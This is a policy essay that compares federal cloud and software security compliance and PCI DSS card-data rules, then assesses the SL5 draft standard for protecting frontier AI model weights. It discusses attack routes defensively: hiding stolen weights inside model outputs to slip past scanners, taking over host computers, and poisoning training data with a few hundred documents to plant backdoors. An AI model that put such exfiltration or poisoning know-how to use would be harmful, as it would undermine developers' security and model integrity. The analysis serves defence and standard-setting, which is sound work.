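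The second pilot ran from November 2025 to March 2026. It tested the approach on moderate-impact services, gave priority to some AI products and drew 14 qualifying submissions. A first group, limited to three participants, received pilot authorisations on 6 March, and six more providers had them by 27 April (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP concluded that the indicators adapt easily to higher security levels and that providers can build the automated tests into their existing tools.

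FedRAMP was judging its own project, and neither recap compares the automated tests with a conventional assessment of the same services. That comparison would be the most useful result because it would show which gaps each method misses. Both recaps do report problems openly. In the first pilot, the quality of submissions ranged from extremely high to "terribly confusing". In the second, assessors were unsure how deeply they were supposed to test. The depth of testing matters to buyers because an automated test with a badly chosen target can pass every three days for a year. FedRAMP found that reviews went faster when the assessor had read the tests' code and when submissions used a consistent data format.

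20x lets providers design much of their own evidence, and FedRAMP has stopped supplying templates. FedRAMP praises this freedom as a way to avoid box-ticking, but it also makes services harder for an agency to compare, since their packages may be organised quite differently.

FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (June 2026) announced that 20x was no longer a pilot. Applications for its first three classes of certification, A to C, opened in August. Class D, which corresponds to the old high-impact category, is still a pilot. Class A is meant as a starting point, and FedRAMP advises agencies not to use a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the provider is seeking a higher class. That resembles a conditional status, except that the agency has to enforce the limit. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* reports that FedRAMP will take no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027 and that existing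 Rev5 authorisations end on 31 December 2028.

### New deadlines and "accepted" vulnerabilities

The 2026 rules also change how providers under both Rev5 and 20x handle open gaps. Because of a directive from CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, FedRAMP made these changes mandatory from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. They apply to any weakness in the service, including an outdated description of a control, not just the software flaws that scanners find.

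The provider first estimates how badly an attacker who exploited the weakness could affect agencies. It also judges whether exploitation is likely and whether an attacker could reach the weakness from the internet. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets a target time for each combination. These are the targets for Class C, in days from the provider's evaluation:

| Estimated effect on agencies | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
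|---|---|---|---|
| Debilitating for several (N5) | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Debilitating for one, or disruptive for several (N4) | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| Disruptive for one (N3) | 16 | 32 | 128 |
| Narrow (N2) | 48 | 128 | 192 |

The targets for the worst cases are much shorter than the old 30-day deadline. A weakness that would disrupt one agency's work is also rated one level higher if it would disrupt several. But the targets are weaker than they look, because they only set out what a provider *should* do, and the provider can meet one by reducing the weakness to a lower rating without removing it. The provider also makes the estimates that determine the target. In the top row, a provider that decides exploitation is unlikely has sixteen days instead of two.

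FedRAMP defends this discretion by arguing that most weaknesses found by scanners are not realistically exploitable, so fixed deadlines make staff work on harmless ones. It warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgements will count against a provider's certification. An assessor must check compliance with every rule at each assessment, which should catch some of these misjudgements.

The ratings measure harm to agencies, so an AI developer could reasonably give a low rating to a weakness in its cloud service that let a thief copy a model's weights without disturbing any agency's work or data. A government partner worried about the theft of weights would need to ask about it separately, even if the service had a clean FedRAMP record.

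A provider has to label any weakness that it has not fully dealt with within 192 days, or does not expect to, as an accepted vulnerability. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires the provider to explain why it has accepted the weakness and to give the weakness's current rating. For an ordinary weakness, the provider also has to estimate when it will next reduce the risk and state whether it is running late. It can leave both out for an accepted one, so the reader may not learn when the risk will be reduced, and the gap changes from an item on a plan of action into something close to a waiver.

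The developer's 167-day plan for its login gap would finish before the label applied. A project that takes years, like the shielded building, would get the label at once, even if the developer had a completion date and was on schedule. A standard for AI developers that borrowed this rule should keep the completion date for slow projects and reserve the label for gaps that nobody intends to close.

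The provider applies the label itself. Under Rev5, an assessor or an agency had to approve an operational requirement, and neither could approve one for a high risk. The new reporting rule requires no approval and sets no upper limit on severity. Agencies can still stop using the service, but they have to notice the entry first. FedRAMP recommends, but does not require, that agencies review accepted vulnerabilities. It suggests that they generally review only those rated N3 or above, when the provider adds them or when the agency's own use of the service changes.

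The rules take a sensible approach to how much detail providers should disclose. Providers must not irresponsibly reveal details that would probably help an attacker, but they must give agencies enough information to decide about risk. Agencies get a readable report at least monthly, and FedRAMP can demand the sensitive details during an investigation.

### The software attestation form

Federal agencies buy software as well as cloud services. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software and used it to get into several agencies. OMB responded in September 2022 with memorandum M-22-18, which required agencies to obtain a self-attestation from software producers before using certain products. CISA released the common form for these attestations in March 2024.

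The supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed the statement. The signer attested that the supplier developed its software in secured environments (with protections such as multi-factor login), tried to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy, recorded where components came from, and used automated checks for vulnerabilities. The signer also promised to notify affected agencies if any part of the statement stopped being true. A supplier could offer an outside assessment instead of its own attestation.

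A supplier that could not attest to a practice had to identify it, describe what it was doing to reduce the risk and give the agency a plan of action. The agency could then keep using the software if it found the documents satisfactory. A 2023 update, M-23-16, also required the agency to ask OMB for an extension. An agency could also ask OMB's director for a temporary waiver, but only in exceptional circumstances.

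This arrangement discouraged suppliers from disclosing gaps. If a supplier signed the whole form, the agency only had to file it. If the supplier declared one gap, the agency had to review a plan and write to the White House. A supplier whose build servers had 40 accounts without a second factor therefore had good reason to decide that its login practices were close enough to the requirement. Signing would have carried some legal risk, but no assessor was due to look at the servers. The agency could not have told from the signed form whether such accounts existed.

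### Evidence, then discretion

President Biden's Executive Order 14144 of 16 January 2025 called for new contract terms requiring suppliers to send CISA machine-readable attestations, supporting evidence and a list of their agency customers. Its stated reason was that some suppliers commit to secure practices but leave well-known, exploitable flaws unfixed. CISA would check every attestation for completeness and test a sample against the evidence. The National Cyber Director, a White House adviser, would publish the results with suppliers' names and could refer failed attestations to the Attorney General.

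President Trump's Executive Order 14306 of 6 June 2025 deleted those provisions but kept NIST's work on guidance for secure software development. In its fact sheet, the White House objected to what it called unproven and burdensome software accounting that put compliance checklists ahead of real investment in security. The order left the 2022 requirement in place, so agencies still had to collect signatures for the next seven months, without the planned checks.

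OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. Its *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) repeats the complaint about unproven and burdensome processes, and adds that the policy diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and neglected insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and write their own assurance policies. They may continue to use the form and may write contracts that entitle them to a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product.

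The criticism about hardware is fair, but it is a reason to add to the form rather than drop it. The burden was probably real too. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the attestation had created some uncertainty for contractors. But OMB's memo gives no figures for the cost and no example of the form doing harm or failing to help.

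The complaint that the attestation form was "unproven" is the weakest. The sampling in the January 2025 order would have measured how often signed attestations were wrong, which is the evidence needed to decide whether they were worth collecting. The government cancelled this test, then withdrew the form partly because nobody had shown that it worked. There were reasonable objections to the test, since suppliers would have had to prepare evidence even if they were never sampled, and a central store of that evidence would have attracted attackers. CISA could have limited both problems by requesting evidence only from the suppliers it selected.

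Agencies that use their new freedom well could benefit from it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes the change as a move away from a standardised, government-wide approach. A defence laboratory can now ask for more than a signature, and an office buying a calendar app can ask for less. But a supplier with twenty agency customers may face twenty sets of questions, and a small agency without specialists may ask none. OMB's software policy now lets agencies decide what to ask, whereas its cloud policy discourages them from asking for more than the common package.

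The common cloud package is useful because an assessor has already looked for gaps, and the provider has to list what the assessor found. The common software form saved agencies from having to question suppliers themselves but gave them little information. An agency that still uses the form can ask for the evidence behind the signature if it has staff who can judge it. The January 2025 order would have required that evidence on behalf of all agencies.

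## Payment cards: a private standard with tiers of self-assessment

Every shop that takes card payments has to protect the card numbers under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which companies wrote and enforce through contracts. The standard has 12 principal requirements, each with many detailed ones under it. An industry body, the PCI Security Standards Council, owns the standard but does not enforce it. Card brands such as Visa and Mastercard, along with acquirers (the banks that handle merchants' card payments), decide who must comply and who must prove it (PCI Security Standards Council, *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard*, 2024).

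Card brands have contracts with acquirers, and acquirers have contracts with merchants, so when a merchant breaks the rules, the brand fines the acquirer. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI Protect cardholder data* forbids the acquirer from claiming that Visa has fined the merchant. The acquirer has an incentive to pass the fine on to the merchant, but whether it can depends on their contract.

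Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) sets fines for larger merchants of up to $25,000 for a first violation in a calendar year, rising to $200,000 for a fourth. After a breach, Mastercard can charge up to $100,000 for each PCI requirement violated, and if the breach exposed at least 50,000 accounts, it can also recover part of what other banks spent on replacing cards. A large retailer could absorb most of these sums. Losing the ability to take cards would be far worse, and the rules also allow for that. An acquirer that drops a merchant for breaking PCI DSS must enter it in a shared database, where the record stays for five years unless the merchant becomes compliant. Other acquirers must check the database before signing up a merchant, though they may still accept one that is listed.

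Mastercard interprets its own rules and hears appeals. An acquirer has 30 days to appeal its share of the cost of a breach and must pay a non-refundable $5,000 fee, and Mastercard's decision on the appeal is final.

### Which merchants check themselves

Visa's *Compliance Validation* separates the duty to comply from the duty to demonstrate compliance. Every merchant has the first duty, but the second depends mostly on how many card payments it takes. Mastercard's levels are as follows, and a merchant that meets Visa's criteria for a level also counts as that level for Mastercard:

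| Level | Mastercard and Maestro transactions a year | Yearly check | Must the merchant prove compliance to Mastercard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Full assessment and report | Yes |
| 2 | More than 1 million, up to 6 million | Self-assessment questionnaire, with a trained assessor for some types | Yes |
| 3 | More than 20,000 online, up to 1 million online | Self-assessment questionnaire | No, but its acquirer reviews the result |
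| 4 | All others | Self-assessment questionnaire, optional | No |

Even a Level 1 merchant can use an internal assessor, an employee whom the Council has certified, instead of an outsider. Mastercard's web page *Site Data Protection Program and PCI* also lists an executive officer of the merchant among those who may sign a Level 1 attestation, unless the law prohibits it. A partner that relies on a merchant's Level 1 status should therefore check who signed the attestation.

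Mastercard once planned stricter rules for Level 2 merchants. American Banker's *MasterCard Revises Level 2 Merchant PCI Measure* reports that the company had told them to pay for an outside assessment by the end of 2010, then made it optional and asked for trained employees by mid-2011 instead. Today a Level 2 merchant that uses one of three questionnaire types must involve an internal or outside assessor. The Defense Department similarly backed away from a stricter requirement when it suspended CMMC Phase 2.

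Mastercard exempts some merchants from the yearly check, though they must still comply with the whole standard. A merchant is eligible if it puts at least 75% of its transactions through chip-reading terminals or uses certain other secure technologies, has had no breach in three years, and has an officer certify that it qualifies. The exemption makes some sense because chips make stolen card data harder to use for counterfeiting, so a lapse at such a merchant should do less harm.

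Mastercard may reclassify any merchant with a confirmed breach as Level 1, so a small shop that had never submitted a questionnaire could need a full assessment. The merchant has 180 days from the end of the forensic investigation to prove full compliance, and Mastercard grants no extensions. Firms that process card data for others always move to Level 1 after a confirmed breach, and have only 90 days.

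Transaction counts are a simple way to decide where to spend assessors' time, since a shop with few customers has few card numbers to lose. But a badly protected small merchant may go unnoticed until its card numbers are stolen.

### A compensating-control worksheet

A merchant that cannot meet a requirement as written may use a compensating control, and has to justify it on a six-line worksheet. Suppose that a retailer has the same problem as the developer with 40 password-only accounts, except that its accounts are on an old order system that handles card numbers. Its worksheet might read:

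| Line | What the retailer writes |
|---|---|
| Constraints | The order system cannot request a second proof of identity, and its maker has stopped updating it. |
| Definition of compensating controls | The 40 accounts accept logins only from four terminals in a locked room. A guard checks badges at the door, and every login alerts the security team. |
| Objective | A stolen password alone should not open the card data. A thief would also have to get into the room. |
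| Identified risk | An employee with a badge could use a colleague's password. |
| Validation | The assessor tried the accounts from six machines outside the room and failed each time, then compared a week of logins with the door records. |
| Maintenance | The security team repeats the test every month and reviews the list of badge holders every quarter. |

The first line is supposed to keep out firms that simply prefer not to comply. WithPCI's *Appendix C Compensating Controls Worksheet*, a copy of the form, limits the option to firms with "legitimate and documented technological or business constraints". The word "business" leaves some room for arguments about cost. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* also rules out using compensating controls retroactively, so if the retailer missed a scan in May, it cannot use a compensating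 control in August to make up for it.

The fourth line is the most useful to a partner because there the retailer must name the attacker whom the locked room would not stop. An assessor could still reject the entry. Another part of PCI DSS already restricts physical access to card data, so the assessor might ask how much the room adds.

SecureTrust's *Compensating Control Requirements for PCI* says that each requirement needs its own worksheet, even if one measure covers several requirements. SecureTrust sells assessments, and the piece, written by an assessor, mentions that some colleagues fill in the worksheet themselves instead of working on it with the client, which comes close to assessing their own work. The Council's new guidance, announced in 2026 in *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, repeats that an assessor who helped design a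 control cannot also assess it.

If the worksheet passes, the retailer reports the requirement as "In Place with CCW" (compensating controls worksheet). The requirement counts as met, as it would in CMMC, but anyone who sees the full answers can tell from the label that the retailer met it with a compensating control.

### The customised approach

Version 4 of PCI DSS added another way to depart from the text of a requirement, called the customised approach. A firm aims to meet the requirement's stated objective by its own means, and does not have to show that a constraint prevents it from following the text. For example, a retailer with modern systems might prefer a new login method that the requirement does not describe, and argue that it meets the same objective.

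The firm has to do more paperwork in return. The PCI Security Standards Council's *The New Approach to Reporting* lists a controls matrix, which sets out the firm's own controls, and a targeted risk analysis. The assessor then has to devise tests for a control that the standard doesn't describe. The firm and the assessor must also agree that the control fully meets the objective, and an assessor who wants to keep the client has some reason to agree.

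Firms cannot use the customised approach in a self-assessment questionnaire. This seems right, because if a merchant chose its own control, designed the test and judged the result, outsiders would have nothing fixed to compare it against. However, questionnaires do allow compensating controls, so a self-assessing merchant can still be the only judge of whether its substitute for a required control is good enough.

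Forvis Mazars' *PCI DSS* (2026), a note from an advisory firm, says that people often confuse the two options. A partner can tell which one a firm used by asking whether it was unable to meet the requirement or chose another method. If it was unable to, the partner should also ask when the old system will be replaced, because the worksheet has no line for an end date.

### What an attestation discloses

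The merchant summarises the results in an attestation of compliance, which goes to its acquirer or the card brand. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire D for Merchants and Attestation of Compliance* (2024) offers five answers for each requirement: in place, in place with a compensating controls worksheet, not applicable, not tested and not in place. If the merchant left any requirement untested, the attestation must describe the assessment as partial, so readers can tell whether a merchant that reports no failures assessed every requirement.

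"Not in place" is a much vaguer answer, because it covers controls that the merchant has not started, controls that are half built and controls that may work but need more testing. A merchant that is not compliant gives a target date for compliance, but it only has to fill in the form's separate action plan for unmet requirements if the acquirer or card brand asks for it. Otherwise, the reader may get the date without the steps for meeting it.

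In December 2022 the Council also removed the answer "In Place with Remediation" from the version 4 form, which had disclosed that the merchant needed to fix something. A merchant that repairs a control shortly before its assessment can now report the same "in place" as one whose control has worked all year.

If a law prevents a firm from meeting a requirement, the firm can declare itself "Compliant but with Legal exception", which works like a waiver but leaves the gap visible. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Frequently Asked Question* on this option explains that the firm must still mark the requirement as not in place, and that the acquirer or card brand must review the case.

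The Council set a common deadline for requirements that would take time to meet. Several new controls in version 4 were optional good practice until 31 March 2025, and merchants that had not yet implemented them could mark them as not applicable. Merchants did not have to request exceptions, and they knew years in advance when the allowance would end.

An attestation also includes a promise about the future. HostedPCI, a payment services company, has published one that an executive officer signed on 15 April 2026. The officer confirmed that the form fairly represents the assessment's results and that the controls "will be maintained at all times". That promise applies to the following year, which the assessment did not cover.

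### What breaches show about compliance

Yearly attestations cannot show how many firms keep that promise, because they record each firm's state when someone was checking. As with contractors' self-scores, measuring this share would take a random sample. Assessors would have to recheck those firms without warning some months after they passed. A company that sells assessments could publish a figure from its own clients, but those clients are not a random sample of merchants, and a low figure would help the company sell more assessments.

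A firm's compliance is usually examined most closely after a theft. Mastercard then requires a forensic investigation, normally by a Council-approved investigator. People in the card industry have often cited these investigations to argue that breached firms were not really compliant. If they are right, the standard may work well when firms follow it. One objection is that these reviews are biased towards finding fault. The investigators know that a thief got in and search until they can explain how, and a single lapse among many detailed requirements makes the firm non-compliant.

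Suppose a forensic team would find at least one lapse in compliance at 80% of all merchants on any given day. It would then find lapses at about 80% of breached merchants even if compliance did nothing to prevent breaches. To find out whether compliance helps, the same team would have to examine similar merchants that had not been breached. A lapse that the thief used is better evidence than one elsewhere in the network, so reports of "non-compliance" that do not separate the two are of little use.

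The investigators also have a commercial interest. Mastercard's rules require them to work for a company qualified to carry out PCI assessments, and such a company would rather blame a client's lapses than the standard it sells assessments against. The merchant's side also has money at stake, because Visa may waive its fines if the investigation finds no evidence of non-compliance before or during the breach, and Mastercard may reduce the acquirer's costs on similar grounds. Mastercard forbids the acquirer to edit the report and can demand the drafts. These rules should stop a breached firm from softening the findings, but they don't prevent hindsight bias in the investigation.

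### What AI developers could copy

A standards body run by AI developers, such as the one that US companies are planning, could borrow much of this. The worksheet would need little change. Setting one future date for all developers to comply would suit controls that depend on chips no supplier yet sells, because developers would not each have to seek a waiver. PCI DSS also requires firms to confirm every year where all their card data is, including in backups. A yearly search for every copy of a model's weights would be the best defence against the forgotten copy that RAND warns about.

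Tiers for frontier AI developers would need a different basis from those for payment cards. Customer numbers would be a poor guide to which developers need an outside assessor, because a small developer can hold weights as dangerous as a large one's. The harm a thief could do with the model would be a better guide.

The penalties are much harder to copy. Mitch and colleagues judge that, of the three regimes they sketch, an industry-led certification would give developers the weakest incentives to take part, since a firm that stayed out would mainly risk its reputation. They add that developers might be more willing to follow rules they had written themselves. Losing one shop has little effect on Mastercard, but expelling one member would badly damage an industry body that has only a handful. Its members would also have to judge themselves and their direct competitors, which the card brands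 do not do when they fine an acquirer over a shop.

Card theft is also easier to detect and to price than the theft of a model's weights. Stolen cards tend to produce fraud, which banks can trace to the shop where the victims all paid. Mastercard then multiplies the number of exposed accounts by a fixed amount to calculate what banks can recover. A thief who copies a model's weights may use them privately for years, and there is no agreed price for the harm. A rule that moved developers to a stricter tier after a theft might therefore rarely apply.

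Cloud hosts are the closest equivalent to the acquirers. They could rent computing power only to certified developers, and tell each other which developers they had dropped for failing certification. This would not affect a developer that owns its data centres, and a host that earns much of its income from one developer would hesitate to cut it off.

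## Security standards written for frontier AI: the SL5 draft and its competitors

In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft written for frontier AI developers. The schemes for defence contractors, cloud providers and shops were not designed to protect model weights.

### The SL5 draft

Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati and four co-authors wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025. About 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, take part in the group's technical work, and a separate group of industry security leaders advises it. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, with a disclaimer that being listed does not imply endorsement. The draft names no developer that has adopted it.

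The task force wants frontier AI infrastructure to be capable of SL5 security, the top of RAND's scale, by 2028 or 2029. It aims for developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and is not asking them to operate at that level now. It mainly has in mind developers close to fully automating their own AI research, because a state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage models that can do that work.

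The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording, fills in its blanks and adds guidance. For example, under control PE-3(8), organisations install access control vestibules, or mantraps, at locations they choose. These are small spaces between two interlocking doors that stop an intruder from following an employee inside. The draft fills in the blank with every entrance to and exit from a Red Zone, its name for the hardened areas where protected models may be stored or used. It also adds multi-factor authentication at the doors, and sensors that detect a second person. Thiergart and colleagues chose this form partly because high-security organisations already use the catalogue, so an overlay shows them only what is new.

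The draft has 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's families:

| Family | Controls | One of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Two people authorise sensitive operations on weights |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software runs on systems that can reach the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | AI chips prove their identity before they exchange data |
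| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Mantraps at every Red Zone entrance and exit |
| Programme management | 1 | A programme to detect and handle insider threats |
| Personnel security | 3 | Repeat background checks every 13 to 18 months, depending on access |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Contracts for AI chips specify their security features |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | The developer tests a sample of AI chips before accepting them |
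| System and communications protection | 11 | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights |
| System and information integrity | 5 | AI chips reject firmware that their manufacturer has not signed |

Most of these controls concern facilities, hardware and staff because those take the longest to prepare. A chip maker has to include security features before it sends a design to be manufactured, so a developer has to ask for them while the chip is still being designed. Builders have to install shielding against radio emissions during a building's construction. The developer needs a programme for vetting and monitoring staff before it can let anyone enter a Red Zone without an escort.

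This focus leaves out much of what SL5 security would require. Later versions are due to build on Impact Level 6, a demanding Defense Department baseline that incorporates FedRAMP's requirements for high-impact services. None of the 43 controls requires multi-factor login for user accounts, so the developer with 40 password-only accounts could meet all 43 without fixing those accounts. A developer that scored 43 out of 43 would have finished its slowest projects but might not have reached SL5.

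### What the draft says about gaps

The draft does not provide for waivers, plans of action or conditional status. Control CA-5 in NIST's catalogue requires a plan of action, but it is not among the draft's 43 controls. A later version could include it, since FedRAMP already expects providers to keep such plans.

The SL5 draft adapts the US intelligence agencies' rules for secure facilities, but has the developer's chief security officer or site security manager approve the facility instead of the government. An appendix lists as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The draft does not specify who decides whether a developer has met the other requirements, or SL5 as a whole.

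The SL5 draft requires developers to do a good deal of testing, including checking that their chips' security features work and trying to extract data from their own networks. But it doesn't require an outside assessor to check the developer. It mentions independent assessors only as an option, in NIST's notes on reviewing components and suppliers.

Compensating measures appear in three places:

- Employees who get provisional access before their vetting is complete need compensating controls, which a separate document on staff vetting specifies.
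- If the market offers too few suppliers for a developer to diversify, it must apply "compensating supply chain risk mitigations".
- If a protected model is not much larger than the outputs that have to leave its network, a limit on outgoing data will not protect it, and the developer needs alternative controls.

The draft does not require the developer in any of these cases to record the substitution, have someone approve it or set an end date. One of the draft's building rules also has an exception. Red Zones may not have windows unless a safety code requires one, and that window must not open and must be shielded.

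Developers have the most freedom in tailoring the requirements. If the draft leaves one of the catalogue's blanks empty, the developer fills it in to suit its own circumstances. Which building requirements apply depends on whether the developer is mainly worried about the theft of weights and cryptographic keys or also about sabotage and the theft of research. The developer also decides which models need SL5 protection, because the draft covers models that pass capability thresholds "designated by the organization". A developer that sets its thresholds high enough has no covered models and therefore no gap to declare.

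Some requirements also specify effort where nobody yet knows how to guarantee the result. Attackers can plant text in training data to corrupt a model, and Thiergart and colleagues consider the best available detection methods insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. The draft therefore requires developers to isolate and screen incoming data and to invest in detection research. Similarly, it requires the strongest staff vetting that a private company can feasibly carry out, although, according to the draft, this may not be enough without government help.

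This is reasonable for a first draft, and Thiergart and colleagues list both problems as open questions. But a developer could meet these controls in full and still be exposed to the attacks they address. It would have no shortfall to report, because the requirement already allows for one. A partner that reads "all controls met" would need to know which controls require a result and which require only an attempt.

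### Other standards in preparation

No published security standard for frontier developers seems to expressly let them take part with disclosed waivers and plans of action. The organisations most likely to write one are at an earlier stage than the SL5 Task Force.

NIST is developing its own overlays for AI. Until October 2026 it called them control overlays for securing AI systems, but an executive order now directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposes five use cases, including one on security controls for developers. The downloadable document, an annotated outline from January 2026, covers organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI.

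In that outline, NIST (2026) assumes that the organisation has already implemented the catalogue's baseline for moderate-impact systems, although it invited other suggestions. If NIST assumes the same for the developer overlay, the overlay will start from a much lower baseline than the SL5 draft. NIST offers the overlays as a starting point, and organisations can skip any control without permission, so NIST would not need a waiver process. Waivers would matter only if a customer or an industry body required the overlay.

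The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is also working on best practice. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes practices that could later inform formal standards, and makes clear that the institute does not want to impose requirements. Rules on who may approve an exception would probably come with those formal standards, if at all.

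Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed creating a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees US brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 李's Chinese-language summary of The Information's report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA's intended tasks include setting rules for reporting incidents, working out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and approving independent auditors.

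SAFA would therefore have much of what a system for disclosing gaps in compliance needs, including approved auditors. But the founders have not settled how membership will work, and the reports do not mention waivers or plans of action. If SAFA grants waivers, some of the first requests will probably come from the companies that created it.

### Three controls in one developer's declaration

The draft's own controls show what a disclosure at this level might look like. Imagine a developer that claims to follow the draft and has met 41 of its 43 controls. It has replaced one of the others and plans to meet the last in 2029. It keeps its weights in what the draft calls a Weight Enclave, an isolated section of a network that has no outside connections. These are three entries from its declaration:

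| Control | What the draft requires | What the developer declares |
|---|---|---|
| PE-3(8), access control vestibules | Mantraps at every Red Zone entrance and exit | Met. Mantraps are working at all six doors. |
| SC-7(10), prevention of data theft | A hardware limit on outgoing data, low enough to make copying the weights infeasible | Replaced. Outputs wait in a holding area until software has scanned them and two employees have approved their release. |
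| SC-49, separation enforced by hardware | AI chips that stop the host computer from reading protected memory, even if an attacker controls the host | Planned for 2029, when the developer expects to receive chips that can do this. |

A visiting partner could check the mantraps in an afternoon, but the other two entries need more explanation.

The limit on outgoing data determines how long it would take to steal the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes (2,000 gigabytes) and the hardware lets out 20 gigabytes a day, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 100 days. This developer has to send out 500 gigabytes of model outputs a day, and a limit that high would let the thief finish in four days. The draft calls for alternative controls in this situation. A partner should still ask whether the developer could reduce the outputs. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's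 intermediate reasoning before the data leaves, or moving the systems that need the most data into the enclave.

The replacement is also weaker in that the holding area works only if the scanner or the two employees recognise that something is wrong, whereas a hardware limit slows a thief even if nobody notices the theft. A thief who hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking outputs might get past both the scanner and the employees. The draft already lists monitoring for hidden data among the measures to be used alongside the limit, so the scanner may add little to what the developer should already be doing.

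The third entry has no basis in the draft, which gives developers no way to declare a control for a later year. But the gap is realistic. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area of the host's processor, whereas the draft calls for the AI chip to control it. The developer cannot fix this alone, so a credible plan would include both the delivery date and the date by which a chip maker agreed to build the feature. Without the chip maker's date, the developer may have little basis for "2029".

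### Why a high score can hide an open route

CMMC and PCI DSS can both count a control as met when a firm uses an accepted substitute. On that basis, the developer has met 42 of 43 controls, or 98%. Without the substitute, it has met 95%. Neither figure shows that the two gaps are on the same route to the weights. An attacker who takes over the host computer could read the weights from the chip's memory, hide them among the outputs and send them through the holding area, and the mantraps would not affect this attack.

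Suppose, for illustration, that a state attacker who has taken over the host would get past the chip's memory protection one time in ten, and past the limit on outgoing data equally often. If the two are independent, the attacker succeeds one time in a hundred. Without the memory protection, the chance rises to one in ten, and if the holding area fails half the time, it rises to one in two. The developer's score has dropped by two percentage points, but the attacker is fifty times as likely to succeed. Assuming independence probably also makes the original defences look stronger than they are, since a capable attacker may find one weakness that defeats both.

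The same problem appears when a score averages over different routes. Suppose there are ten routes to the weights, and the defences stop 99% of attempts on nine but only 50% on the tenth. The average is about 94%. An amateur who picks a route at random succeeds about 6% of the time, so the average describes that risk quite well. A state team with years to study the developer will look for the tenth route, where half of its attempts will succeed. Scores are therefore most misleading for the attackers that SL5 is supposed to stop.

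Some controls in the draft protect almost everything else. An attacker who can alter a chip during manufacture "can install hardware backdoors that bypass all other security mechanisms". Someone who can change the chip's firmware can turn off its memory isolation and encryption. CMMC refuses conditional status to firms with serious gaps, whatever their total score. At SL5 that rule might exclude everyone for several years, because current commercial chips do not meet all the hardware requirements.

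The ranking can also go wrong in the other direction. A second developer might have no supplier inventory, late supplier reviews, overdue staff agreements, incomplete design documents and out-of-date risk ratings for its jobs. It would meet 38 of the 43 controls, or 88%. These lapses make mistakes more likely, and a patient attacker might eventually benefit from one. But none of them provides a way to copy the weights, so this developer could easily be the safer of the two.

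A more informative disclosure would report the strongest attacker that the defences on each route should stop, and use the lowest result as the overall rating. The first developer might claim SL5 for its doors but only SL3 for the route through the host, making it SL3 overall. Someone would have to test the routes to assign those ratings, and could still miss one. The developer would also have to keep the full list of routes confidential.

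Percentages can also mislead when the attacker wants to change a model rather than steal it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. If an attacker put 250,000 such documents online and a developer's filter caught 99.9% of them, 250 would still get into the training data. Frontier models are much larger, but Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents could work on a model of any size. A partner therefore learns little from a filter's success rate without an estimate of how many documents an attacker could plant.

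### Phased levels or waivers

Banerjee and Aarne propose that NIST create voluntary frameworks with concrete technical guidance for protecting AI systems throughout their development. They focus mostly on integrity, which means keeping a model free of secret or unauthorised changes. RAND's report on model weights sets out a scale for protection against theft, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that no equivalent framework defines security levels for integrity. They expect market incentives alone to produce too little of the necessary research and engineering.

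The proposal also includes exercises in which teams from US intelligence agencies would attack developers' infrastructure while private security companies tried to poison the developers' models. These exercises would test whether the frameworks worked. If the attackers succeeded against a developer that had followed all the guidance, NIST would know what to revise.

A voluntary framework could introduce its levels one at a time. For example, NIST might ask developers to complete SL3 by the end of 2027 and SL4 two years later, leaving SL5 until suitable chips are on sale. Alternatively, it could open a demanding level immediately and let developers join with waivers for requirements they cannot yet meet.

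Phased levels make the label much easier to understand. A partner that reads "SL3 complete" does not need to find out which parts the developer skipped. The developer waiting for chips until 2029 needs no waiver, because it has not claimed the level that requires them. If it got a waiver and called itself SL5, the label would suggest protection against the most capable states even though attackers could still get in through its host computers.

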